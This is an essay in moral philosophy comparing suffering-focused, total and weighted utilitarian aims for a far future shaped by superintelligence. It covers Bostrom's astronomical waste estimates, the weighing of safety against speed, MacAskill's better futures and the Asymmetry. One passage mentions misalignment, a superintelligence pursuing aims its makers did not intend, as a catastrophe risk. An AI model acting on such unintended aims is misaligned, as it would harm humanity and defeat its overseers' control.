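# Reducing suffering, raising total welfare and gaining knowledge as aims for cosmic-scale intelligence

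## The question and the ways of adding up welfare

Philosophers who write about the far future disagree about what minds far more capable than ours should aim for if they could one day shape large parts of the universe. Some think such minds should end suffering. Others think they should fill the universe with happy lives, or create the largest possible surplus of happiness over suffering. Some think that understanding the universe is valuable in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happier. These aims often overlap in everyday life, since curing a disease serves most of them, but they can conflict on a cosmic scale.

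Superintelligences and digital minds are both hypothetical. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A digital mind is one that runs on a computer. If it is conscious, things can go well or badly for it, as they can for a person or an animal. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted simulated human lives among those that a spacefaring civilisation could sustain, which is one reason his totals are so high.

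Welfare is how well or badly a being's life or experience goes for that being. It is positive above a zero level and negative below it. Hedonists think that only feelings make a life good or bad, so for them welfare consists of happiness and suffering, which Knutsson (2016) describes as roughly feeling good and feeling bad. Other accounts of welfare add satisfied desires, achievement or friendship. Knutsson thinks that the puzzles about weighing the good against the bad arise on any account.

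A thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good through its effects. The same thing can be good in one way and bad in the other. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* explains that a hedonist can accept that a pleasure was good in itself and still regret it because it led to a great deal of pain later.

Choices about the far future also determine how many beings will exist, so comparing their outcomes requires a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of beings exist at different levels of welfare. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines a population as a function that assigns to each level of lifetime welfare the number of people who live at that level. The axiology determines which populations are at least as good as which others. This ranking does not by itself determine how to act,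 since someone can believe that a world with less suffering is better and also that some ways of bringing it about are impermissible. Utilitarians add the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

### Four formulas

Write H for the total happiness in an outcome, summed over everyone who ever lives in it, and S for the total suffering. The main views then differ in what they take the best outcome to be:

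- Positive utilitarianism: the outcome with the greatest H.
- Total utilitarianism: the outcome with the greatest H − S.
- Negative utilitarianism: the outcome with the least S.
- Weighted views: the outcome with the greatest H − wS, where the weight w is more than 1.

Setting w to 0 gives the positive view, and setting it to 1 gives the total view. As w increases, the ranking approaches that of the negative view.

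Negative utilitarianism has several versions, which the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, though he rejects all of them. On the absolute version, which is the formula above, only suffering counts. The lexical version lets happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, but no amount of happiness makes up for even a pinprick. On the lexical threshold version, happiness can outweigh small pains, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness for others can outweigh it. No choice of w captures this view, because it depends on whether any of the suffering lies beyond the threshold, and the totals H and S do not contain that information. Ord's weak version is the weighted view. He allows that its exchange rate might be a curve instead of a constant, and Knutsson draws several such curves. On one of them, each further unit of a person's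 suffering is worse than the unit before, and on another, the value of a person's happiness levels off towards a ceiling. A constant w is the simplest case, a straight line on each side of zero.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses "suffering-focused ethics" for views that place primary or particular importance on preventing suffering. Most of these views leave room for other values, and most people who put suffering first are not negative utilitarians of any kind.

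The name "positive utilitarianism" has two senses. In the strict sense it is the limiting view that counts H alone. In the looser sense it is ordinary utilitarianism, named to contrast with the negative kind. The usage of R. N. Smart, who coined the term "negative utilitarianism" in 1958, is harder to classify. *Negative Utilitarianism* glosses the positive view as "Maximise happiness" and remarks that it incidentally covers much of the same ground as the negative view, since a tortured person may well turn out to be less happy. Read literally, that is H alone, with suffering mattering only where it displaces happiness. But Smart was defending familiar utilitarian judgements against the new negative view, and nothing in his argument depends on agony having no weight of its own. The philosopher James Griffin's "Positive Doctrine", which Knutsson discusses, clearly fits the looser sense, because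 it makes the obligation to eliminate unhappiness exactly as strong as the obligation to promote happiness.

The strict view is hard to believe because it implies that adding a million beings in constant agony to a happy world would make it no worse, as long as no one's happiness was lowered. The view is useful as a mirror image of absolute negative utilitarianism, which likewise gives no weight to the loss of any amount of joy.

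### Three futures

An invented example shows how much the formulas' results can differ. In the Empty future nobody is left to feel anything. In the Small future a modest civilisation lives well, with very little suffering. In the Vast future minds spread across many galaxies, with an enormous amount of happiness and a good deal of suffering. The units are arbitrary.

| Future | H | S | Positive: H | Total: H − S | Negative: −S | Weighted: H − 60S |
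|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 | −1 | 40 |
| Vast | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | −20,000 | −200,000 |

On the positive and total views, Vast ranks first, Small second and Empty last. The negative view reverses this order. If suffering is given 60 times the weight of happiness, Small ranks first, Empty second and Vast last, so a universe with fifty times as much happiness as suffering ranks below a universe with nobody in it.

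A future becomes worse than nothing when the weight on suffering exceeds its ratio of happiness to suffering, which is 50 for Vast and 100 for Small. The weighted order therefore matches the total utilitarian's below a weight of about 50, the last column's between 50 and 100, and the negative utilitarian's above 100. Once the weight passes 50, Vast's size doesn't help it, because doubling everything in it would double the deficit.

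People can also reach these verdicts without disagreeing about weights. A total utilitarian who expected the Vast future to contain 1,200,000 units of suffering would also value it at −200,000. Ord describes a similar position, held by people who accept the ordinary symmetric theory but still concentrate on suffering because they believe that it predominates in most lives, or merely that relieving it is often the more effective way to do good. He finds the latter view perfectly reasonable.

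On all four views in the table, the value of a superintelligence is instrumental. It is good or bad depending on its effects on H and S. If it is conscious, its own happiness and suffering also go into the totals, but its intelligence does not. Anyone who thinks knowledge has final value would have to add another term to the formulas.

### Where the views come from

The total view descends from Jeremy Bentham and from James and John Stuart Mill, for whom the basic demand of ethics was the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* places Sidgwick at the culmination of that tradition, and he made the sum explicit for populations of different sizes. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he asked how far a utilitarian should want the population to grow. Economists of his day often assumed that growth should stop where average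 happiness is highest. Sidgwick answered that it should continue until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum, even if those already alive lose some happiness as a result. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism*, a blog post by a critic of the total view, lists this passage among the errors it attributes to Sidgwick. The total view has nevertheless become standard, and *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives it and hedonism as the two elements that distinguish classical utilitarianism from related theories.

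Negative utilitarianism traces back mainly to a remark by Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper wrote that, from the moral point of view, "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", and proposed replacing the greatest happiness with the least avoidable suffering for all. As Ord recounts, Popper offered this as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and not as a complete ethics. He said so again after Smart pointed out that a strict minimiser of suffering would want to destroy the human race painlessly.

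Ord says that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever held the view. In a reply, Knutsson names several who come near it. J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of" negative utilitarian, Clark Wolf defended a negative principle for social and population choices, and Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism" that he thought almost everyone could accept whatever their other commitments. These examples make Ord's claim look too strong, though each of the three adds a qualification and none clearly holds that only total suffering matters.

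Nick Bostrom and David Pearce applied the two lines of thought to the far future. They founded the World Transhumanist Association together in 1998, according to the EA Forum, an online forum on doing good effectively. Pearce's 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, calls for the abolition of suffering in all sentient life through biotechnology and other technologies, and Ord takes him to hold a version of the lexical threshold view. In his paper, Bostrom considers how many happy lives the accessible universe could hold and what that number implies for a total utilitarian. Both men regard advanced technology as the means, but they differ over whether it should be used to reduce suffering or to raise total welfare.

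### One scale for happiness and suffering

Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper separates the measurement question of how much happiness and suffering there is from the philosophical question of how to weigh one against the other. In the formulas, H and S are the measured amounts of happiness and suffering, and w is the moral weight. This separation works only if happiness and suffering can be measured on the same scale.

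Sidgwick wrote that the most fundamental assumption in the idea of a greatest happiness is that pleasures and pains have definite quantitative relations to each other. If every pain stands in some finite ratio to every pleasure, one can trade intensity against duration, and a mild pleasure that lasts long enough will balance a shorter, more intense one. The scale also requires what he called a "hedonistic zero", a perfectly neutral feeling from which pleasure is measured upwards and pain downwards, as negative pleasure.

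The position of the zero affects whether total and negative utilitarians disagree. Epicurus held that freedom from pain is the highest pleasure, and that beyond this point pleasure can vary but not increase. Sidgwick dismissed this as contrary to common experience. But if Epicurus was right and the zero is set at painlessness, no welfare lies above zero. H is then zero in every outcome and H − S becomes −S, so total and negative utilitarians would rank all outcomes the same way.

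The usual graphs of these views depend on strong conditions, which Knutsson spells out. Happiness and suffering must both be measurable on a single ratio scale, with a zero point and with numbers that support claims such as "twice as much". The amounts must be matters of fact that an observer could in principle establish without making a value judgement, and they must be comparable between people. *The Quantification of 'Happiness'*, a thesis from McMaster University, argues that the requirement of a shared scale fails, so that utilitarianism has two separate components, one for pleasure and one for suffering. If so, the positive and negative views could still rank the three futures, because the positive view needs only a scale of happiness and the negative view only a scale of suffering. The total and weighted views could not rank any pair of them, since each step from Empty to Small to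 Vast adds both happiness and suffering.

Ord uses the missing scale to object specifically to the weighted view. He argues that happiness and suffering have no obvious natural unit, so one has to construct a common unit. Defining it by moral importance makes a unit of suffering matter exactly as much as a unit of happiness, so w must be 1. Defining it by how much each contributes to a person's own welfare allows a weight above 1, but the weighted view then condemns some bargains that leave everyone involved better off.

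Knutsson replies that one needs a neutral way of matching units of suffering and happiness to claim that they have the *same* weight, just as one does to claim that a unit of suffering has more. One candidate that leaves the answer open is the smallest difference in feeling that a being can notice, which the economist Francis Edgeworth and later the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö used as the unit. With this unit, the claims of equal and unequal weight are both substantive and coherent. So Knutsson seems right that incoherence is no special problem for the weighted view, although this does not affect Ord's point about bargains.

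Knutsson largely accepts a deeper doubt, found in Griffin and Thomas Hurka, that perhaps nobody can say how large a suffering is compared with a happiness without already judging how much it matters. Suppose someone claims that the misery of a depressed person on the point of suicide is equal in size to the joy of a researcher who makes the discovery she has worked towards all her life. Someone with more negative leanings replies that the joy is far too small, and that only a heroin rush, or a happiness no human being has yet felt, would match that misery. Both have the same facts, and no measurement will settle their disagreement.

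A person who puts the suffering in the Vast future at 20,000 and gives it a weight of 60 gets a total of −200,000, and so does a person who puts the same suffering at 1,200,000 and gives it no extra weight. Without an independent unit, nothing distinguishes a large w from a large S, and it is misleading to call one of these people asymmetric and the other symmetric. They clearly agree about the Vast future, and both disagree with anyone who would choose it. It is safest to read w as how grave someone judges suffering to be compared with happiness. For those who believe in objective units, such as Tännsjö and, on the asymmetric side, the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, w can be a literal weight.

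Even with a perfect scale for each person's welfare, one can refuse to add welfare across beings. Popper objected above all to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". A total also doesn't show how the suffering is distributed. The single unit of suffering in the Small future could be toothaches spread over many happy lives, or it could all fall on one person whose life is not worth living. H and S don't distinguish these cases, but Mogensen's welfare levels would, because they apply to whole lives.

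In return, the sum has the advantage of separability, which means that the comparison between two outcomes does not depend on beings whom the choice leaves unaffected. Ranking outcomes by average welfare lacks this property, because whether a new life raises the average depends on how everyone else has fared, including the ancient Egyptians. Derek Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on a decision to have children. A plain sum avoids this implication. A settled galaxy adds the same amount to the total whatever the rest of the universe contains, and a second identical galaxy adds that amount again.

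## Why total welfare makes the size of the cosmos matter

If a second identical galaxy adds as much value as the first, a total utilitarian needs to know how many galaxies a civilisation could settle, how many people could live in them, and for how long. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom made rough estimates for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It is only a small part of what might be reachable, but he thought it was big enough to make the point.

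### Counting the lives

Stars shine whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom regards the unused energy as waste, because it could have sustained people with lives worth living. He estimates how many by multiplying the number of stars by the number of minds each star could power.

He puts the number of stars at 10¹³, or ten trillion. He supposes that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by a star, could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, and simulating its surroundings would not take much more. For readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious, he also estimates the number of biological humans, assuming ten billion live around an average star.

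| | Digital minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Minds per star | 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Minds at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay, at a century each | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The last row comes from dividing the figures per century by about 3.2 billion, the number of seconds in a century. Bostrom rounds the digital figure up to 10²⁹, about three times too high, and the biological one down to "over 10¹³". The rounding doesn't matter, since any of the inputs could be wrong by a much larger factor. He also mentions a far higher estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

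A civilisation starting from Earth could affect regions far beyond the supercluster. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how far it could ever reach, given that space is expanding. About 95% of the galaxies now visible are already out of reach, but some 20 billion remain, with at least 10²¹ stars, a hundred million times Bostrom's count. Bostrom warns, however, that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled much of it first.

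To get from lives to value, he assumes the lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly think most lives are worthwhile even now, and because a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation that could provide such conditions might not do so for every mind it creates. If the average life turned out to be bad, the same multiplication would produce an equally enormous loss.

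Bostrom's argument also assumes that each additional life counts for as much as the ones before it, and that welfare does not count for less merely because it comes later. It does not depend on hedonism, since it works equally well for someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty, provided that these also add up across people.

He thinks that both conditions can be relaxed. He seems right about the first. Suppose a civilisation's value depends partly on its diversity, which grows more slowly as the population rises. The total value remains astronomical as long as a significant part of it still grows in proportion to the population. If *all* value levelled off, a single galaxy might achieve nearly everything worth having, and the others would hardly matter. Those who reject any levelling off have to accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely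 worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

The second condition permits less discounting than one might infer from Bostrom's remark that "some degree" of it is harmless. Suppose that settlement begins in 10,000 years and then supports 10³⁸ lives per century. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that entire future is worth about two millionths of one life today. At 0.01% a year, it is worth more than 10³⁹ lives. So the argument holds only if the discount rate is very small or falls over time. Utilitarians usually don't face this problem, because they reject any discounting of welfare. They think a headache is just as bad if it happens later.

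### Safety before speed

Bostrom concludes that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk is worth far more than spreading early, because a civilisation might never spread at all. He reaches this conclusion although each second of delay loses over ten trillion potential lives, even on the lower count. He defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

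Suppose a settled civilisation would last T years and support the same number of lives each year. A delay of d years then loses d/T of the total, while raising the chance of success by one percentage point gains a hundredth of the total. The two are equal when d is T/100, so if T is a billion years, one percentage point offsets a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last several billion years, which is why Bostrom says "over 10 million". The number of lives cancels out, so someone who accepts only the biological count should reach the same conclusion as someone who accepts the digital one.

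The result depends on T. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) lists several possible lifespans for humanity. If we last as long as a typical mammalian species, we have more than 200,000 years left. The Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and stars will keep forming for trillions. Even with the shortest lifespan, a one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of about 2,000 years.

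Other estimates also suggest that delay loses little compared with even a small existential risk. Paul Christiano reasons that because the universe has existed for about ten billion years, one shouldn't expect its usefulness to decay by more than about one part in ten billion per year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the yearly loss of potential, as galaxies recede out of reach, at about one part in five billion. One percentage point of existential risk therefore loses as much as 50 million years of delay on Ord's figure and 100 million on Christiano's. The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, which follows Christiano's reasoning, calculates that a decade's delay loses about a billionth of the attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth, a million times as much.

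Discounting future welfare would make speed matter again. At a rate of 0.01% a year, the future would still be astronomically valuable, but a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify a delay of only about a century. The case for patience therefore depends on not discounting even more than the case for caring about the far future does.

Advanced intelligence matters to this argument in three ways. It is the likely means of settlement, since nobody today can build a planet-sized computer or send one to another star. It may also make up most of the population, if the minds are digital. Finally, it is a source of the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists misalignment, in which a superintelligence pursues aims its makers did not intend, among the dangers that could end in catastrophe. He also expects that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent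 war and counter engineered weapons. For a total utilitarian, then, when superintelligence arrives matters almost entirely because it changes the chance that things go well. Waiting ten years would be worthwhile if it made catastrophe even slightly less likely overall, but not if it left humanity exposed to worse dangers from other sources.

The calculation has a gap because T describes a civilisation that has already become safe. Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, for ever. Humanity could then expect to survive for five centuries, counting the present one. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to six, a gain of one century however large the universe is. The astronomical figures therefore depend on the risk one day falling almost to zero. Spreading across many stars might bring this about, because few disasters could reach all the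 settlements at once, though a hostile superintelligence might be able to follow them. The assumption that the risk will fall this far is empirical, and Bostrom's paper does little to support it.

### Tiny chances of vast value

Bostrom adds that even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing, and that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's first four priorities. Many readers stop agreeing at the second claim, which ranks safety above every other aim as well as above speed.

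At 10³⁸ lives per century, a billion years of settlement would contain 10⁴⁵ lives. An action that raised the chance of reaching that future by one in 10³⁰ would be worth 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, more than a hundred thousand times the present population of the Earth. Someone who maximises expected welfare should therefore prefer it to saving everyone now alive from certain death, if saving them had no effect on the far future. Yet the action would almost certainly achieve nothing, and philosophers often use the word "fanaticism" for a willingness to choose it anyway because of its expected value.

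One response is to ignore chances below some threshold. But chances add up when many people face them. If a million people each took an independent one-in-a-million risk of destroying the world, the world would probably end, even though each could dismiss their own risk as too small to consider. Any threshold also looks arbitrary. A second response is to put a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be, so that a tiny chance of it has only a tiny value. This works, but it gives up the idea that started the argument, that each additional galaxy adds as much value as the last.

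Estimates of such small chances also need evidence, but no evidence could show that a particular donation raises the probability of a good future by one in 10³⁰ instead of lowering it by the same amount. The direction matters as much as it does for a large effect. I think this objection is more damaging in practice, because it applies even to people who accept fanaticism.

Neither problem affects the comparison between safety and speed, because the same vast number appears on both sides and cancels. The case for reducing existential risk also doesn't have to rest on tiny probabilities. If a large research effort could lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save, in expectation, eight million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting future lives. One contributor's share of that effect might be one in many millions, but people vote and wear seat belts because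 of chances not much larger. The objection does seem to defeat the claim that any effect on the far future, however slight and speculative, takes priority over everything else.

### Surviving and flourishing

Bostrom's calculation has two outcomes, a settled universe and a failure, but the philosopher William MacAskill also distinguishes degrees of success. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that a civilisation could survive, and even be wonderful by present standards, while achieving only a small fraction of what was possible.

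Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, derives a formula for this. It sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, at 1. Let p be the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that fixes the value of the future near zero, and let f be the expected value of the future if it does. The expected value is then p × f + (1 − p) × 0, or p × f. The formula leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries because the paper assumes that nothing done now can change it.

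Making survival certain would raise the product from p × f to f, a gain of (1 − p) × f. Making the surviving future as good as the best feasible one would instead raise it to p, a gain of p × (1 − f). MacAskill compares the two gains for three pairs of estimates.

| Survival (p) | Flourishing (f) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
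| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

In the last row, survival is nearly certain but the future is nearly worthless compared with what it could be, so the shortfall in flourishing is almost 10,000 times the size of the survival problem. The exact ratio is 9,801, which is the odds of surviving (99 to 1) multiplied by the odds against flourishing (also 99 to 1).

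This number is easy to overinterpret. It compares complete solutions to both problems, or equal fractions of each, and a hundredth of the gap in flourishing is a much bigger change than a hundredth of a 1% risk. Adding one percentage point to flourishing is worth 99 times as much as adding one to survival, and only 8 times as much in the first row. Forethought also gives a case with survival at 65% and flourishing at 50%, where flourishing is only 1.9 times as large a problem as survival. The size of a problem also doesn't determine how easy it is to reduce. MacAskill thinks flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably the harder one to make progress on, and he concludes only that the two have roughly similar priority. Work on flourishing would include preventing a small group from seizing power with the help of AI, deciding who may use resources in space, and settling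 what rights digital minds should have. Much of this requires international regulation, and some people would oppose it out of self-interest.

Most of the ratio comes from the low values of f, which assume that value does not diminish with scale. If value is proportional to resources, a happy civilisation that uses a hundredth of the stars available to it achieves about a hundredth of the possible value. But if value levels off, the same civilisation may be close to the best feasible future, and securing its survival again becomes the larger task.

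MacAskill's view conflicts with Bostrom's less than it appears to. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a drastic and permanent loss of potential, which surely covers a future stuck at 1% of its possible value. MacAskill classes the same future as survival with poor flourishing. Someone who took Bostrom's definition literally would already be working on both survival and flourishing.

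Forethought adds two reasons for thinking that survival is worth less than it looks. The first is that if humans died out, another species on Earth might eventually develop a civilisation, or aliens might settle the same region, so some of the value would not be lost. The second is that catastrophes may be more likely in worlds whose futures are less valuable. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average flourishing is 10%. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in the badly run world, so the expected flourishing of the future they save is only 1.9%. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what the simple formula implies.

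### Futures worse than nothing

Forethought assumes that f is positive. When f is negative, a higher chance of survival makes the total worse. If f is −0.2, for example, raising survival from 80% to 90% moves the total from −0.16 to −0.18. The ratio in the table also loses its meaning, because certain survival is no longer a gain. Improving f is good whether f is positive or negative, which gives work on flourishing an advantage that MacAskill's ratios don't include.

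An average can also be positive when some of the possible futures are terrible. A 90% chance of a future worth 0.12 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.08 average 0.1, the same as a guaranteed 0.1. MacAskill counts s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, as failures of flourishing, although the series concentrates on making good futures better. In draft work he gives bads such as suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. At those weights, the Vast future would still be well above zero, because it has fifty units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

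The example of the two worlds shows that preventing extinction can seem clearly worthwhile given the average future, yet have negative expected value. Suppose flourishing is 22% in the well-run world and −2% in the badly run one, with the risks unchanged. The average is still 10%, but the expected value of a rescued future is now −0.8%, because rescues happen mostly in the badly run world. Forethought acknowledges this possibility in a note. It is uncomfortable for total utilitarians, who would have to judge the quality of the particular world they were saving and not just humanity's average prospects.

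### If only existing people count

Aiming to raise total welfare gives weight to people who will never exist if things go badly. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. It therefore gives the 10⁴⁵ possible lives no weight of their own.

In 2003 Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view. On that view, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He compared this loss to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't dominate every other concern. But he also thought it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some of those people would survive to enjoy a settled universe. If they did, and if greater mental powers and longer lives kept adding to their welfare,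 they might each gain billions of years of excellent experience. Because they can gain this only if the technology arrives before they die, someone with a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

Bostrom returned to this side of the question in 2026 with a deliberately simple model. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

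Few people would accept that gamble, and the model's assumptions explain some of their reluctance. It treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40, although most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. It also adds up years across people. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies, so a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years each would count as an improvement. Popper objected to this kind of trade between persons. Bostrom's later models include diminishing returns, which make people more cautious, and priority for the worse off, which favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose by gambling and less time to wait.

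Launching later is also an option, and safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's formula for existing people, the best wait is then about eight months. A total utilitarian would replace the yearly chance of an individual's death with the yearly loss to the whole future, which makes the best wait far longer.

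| Yearly cost of waiting | Best time to launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people: 1 in 40 | 8 months | 19% |
| Loss of cosmic resources: 1 part in 10 billion | about 180 years | about 1 in a billion |
| Other existential risks: 1 in 10,000 | about 50 years | 0.1% |
| Other existential risks: 1 in 500 | about 23 years | 2% |

The long waits assume that research keeps removing a tenth of the risk every year, which is unlikely. If progress stalled, waiting would stop being useful much sooner. Still, the table shows that wasted starlight barely affects the timing, even for a total utilitarian. The reason not to wait for centuries is that something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the danger from AI against these other dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be a rational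 gamble for humanity as a whole.

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards the capability, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment. During that pause, researchers could study the actual system and learn the most. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper does not retract Bostrom's 2003 conclusion. He explains in the preface that he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but left it out for length. In the online discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, though it might be one component of a more plausible view.

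This view would need to be combined with something else, because the simple version has a serious flaw. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes which people come into existence. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that such a decision would then typically make no future person better or worse off. On the simple version, a policy that left the 23rd century in misery would wrong nobody if different people would have lived under the alternative. Avoiding this result requires giving some weight to the welfare of people whose existence depends on the choice. If good lives count as well as bad ones, the vast number of possible future lives matters again. If only bad lives count, a larger universe could make the outcome much worse but not better.

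## Why some views give suffering more weight than happiness

In philosophy, the Asymmetry is the idea that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, while creating a happy person makes it no better. It is one of several reasons for giving suffering more weight, and different reasons lead to different views. People who find suffering more urgent than happiness tend towards a weighted view, while those who think nothing can make up for torture tend towards a lexical threshold view. The best support for strict negative utilitarianism comes from a theory of what happiness is.

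### Happiness that nobody misses

The Center on Long-Term Risk asks readers to imagine a traveller who has time to visit only one of two planets. On the first, the traveller could make a thousand miserable beings happy. The second is empty, and the traveller could fill it with a million happy beings. If each miserable being would go from −10 to 10, helping them adds 20,000 units of welfare, while creating a million beings at 10 adds ten million. A total utilitarian should therefore choose the empty planet, but many people would help the miserable beings instead. Yet almost nobody would create a million miserable beings to keep a thousand happy, so people do seem to count the suffering of beings who don't exist yet.

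The usual explanation is that nobody on the empty planet is going without anything. MacAskill is unconvinced, and claims in his book *What We Owe the Future* that any argument for thinking it bad to create a life of suffering is also a good argument for thinking it good to create a flourishing one. Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, replies in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022) that some arguments support only the first conclusion. He reasons that suffering is a problem for the being who suffers, while a lack of pleasure is a problem only for someone who exists and misses it.

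In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023), Vinding writes that he used to find the absence of sentient life tragic, mostly because he wanted to be consistent. If death is bad because it ends a happy life, then failing to start a happy life seemed just as bad, since both leave less sentience in the world. To resist this reasoning, one has to find something bad about death besides the lost happiness, most obviously that it thwarts plans and wishes a living person already has.

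The Asymmetry also seems to imply that a couple who could conceive either a very happy child or a fairly happy one faces two equally neutral choices, because on this view new happiness adds nothing. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk calls this result strange. In the online discussion of Vinding's critique, one commenter argues that an impartially benevolent person should care about beings who would be passionately glad to exist. Another replies that no one who doesn't exist is desperate to exist, and that being grateful for life doesn't prove that coming into existence was a benefit.

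The Asymmetry doesn't settle how to weigh happiness against suffering. As Vinding points out, someone can think new happy lives are good and still deny that they make up for miserable ones.

### Happiness as the absence of craving

According to Lukas Gloor's theory of tranquilism, which the Center on Long-Term Risk connects with Buddhism and Epicurus, an experience is bad to the extent that the subject craves for it to be different, and an experience free of craving is already perfect. On this view, pleasure and suffering are not opposite ends of one scale. Most of the time something bothers us slightly, such as a tight shoe, thirst, boredom or a worry. Pleasure stops us from noticing these things, so we come to think of it as good in itself. But someone absorbed in work or deep in meditation may also want nothing changed, without feeling intense pleasure. If tranquilism is right, that person's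 experience could not be better. Total and negative utilitarians would then agree, just as they would if Epicurus was right about where the zero lies.

In the Center's main thought experiment, a thousand Buddhist monks sit perfectly content in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would release a gas that makes them extremely euphoric. Pressing it seems kind but hardly important, and relieving someone's mild headache elsewhere might well come first. No one would think it so unimportant if a thousand people's mild suffering were turned into agony.

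The story supports a weaker claim than tranquilism makes. A reader who would press the button if doing so had no downside already thinks euphoria adds something, even if it is never urgent. Some of the indifference may also come from a preference for leaving things as they are, since sending euphoric monks back to plain contentment looks more like a loss. The Center considers this objection and thinks it weakens the intuition but doesn't remove it.

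Critics also complain that a world of permanent contentment would lack love, feasts and finished novels. The Center replies that these would seem like losses only to an outsider, because nobody in such a world would feel bored or unfulfilled. But it accepts that people have long-term goals as well as momentary cravings, and that morality may have to consider both. Tranquilism is therefore a theory of what makes experiences good or bad, which leaves room for other things to matter.

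### Urgency and torment

Many people put suffering first because they think it makes a stronger demand on others than happiness does. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Many Roads Lead to Prioritizing Suffering Reduction* argues that one can reach this position without being a consequentialist, for instance from the Golden Rule. In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious (2025) observes that ethicists often suppose that suffering has special moral significance, and that many regard its relief as a main goal of medicine. He discusses suffering as distress in response to a threat to something one cares about. On that account, a runner whose legs burn near the finish line may not be suffering, while a diagnosis can cause great suffering without any pain.

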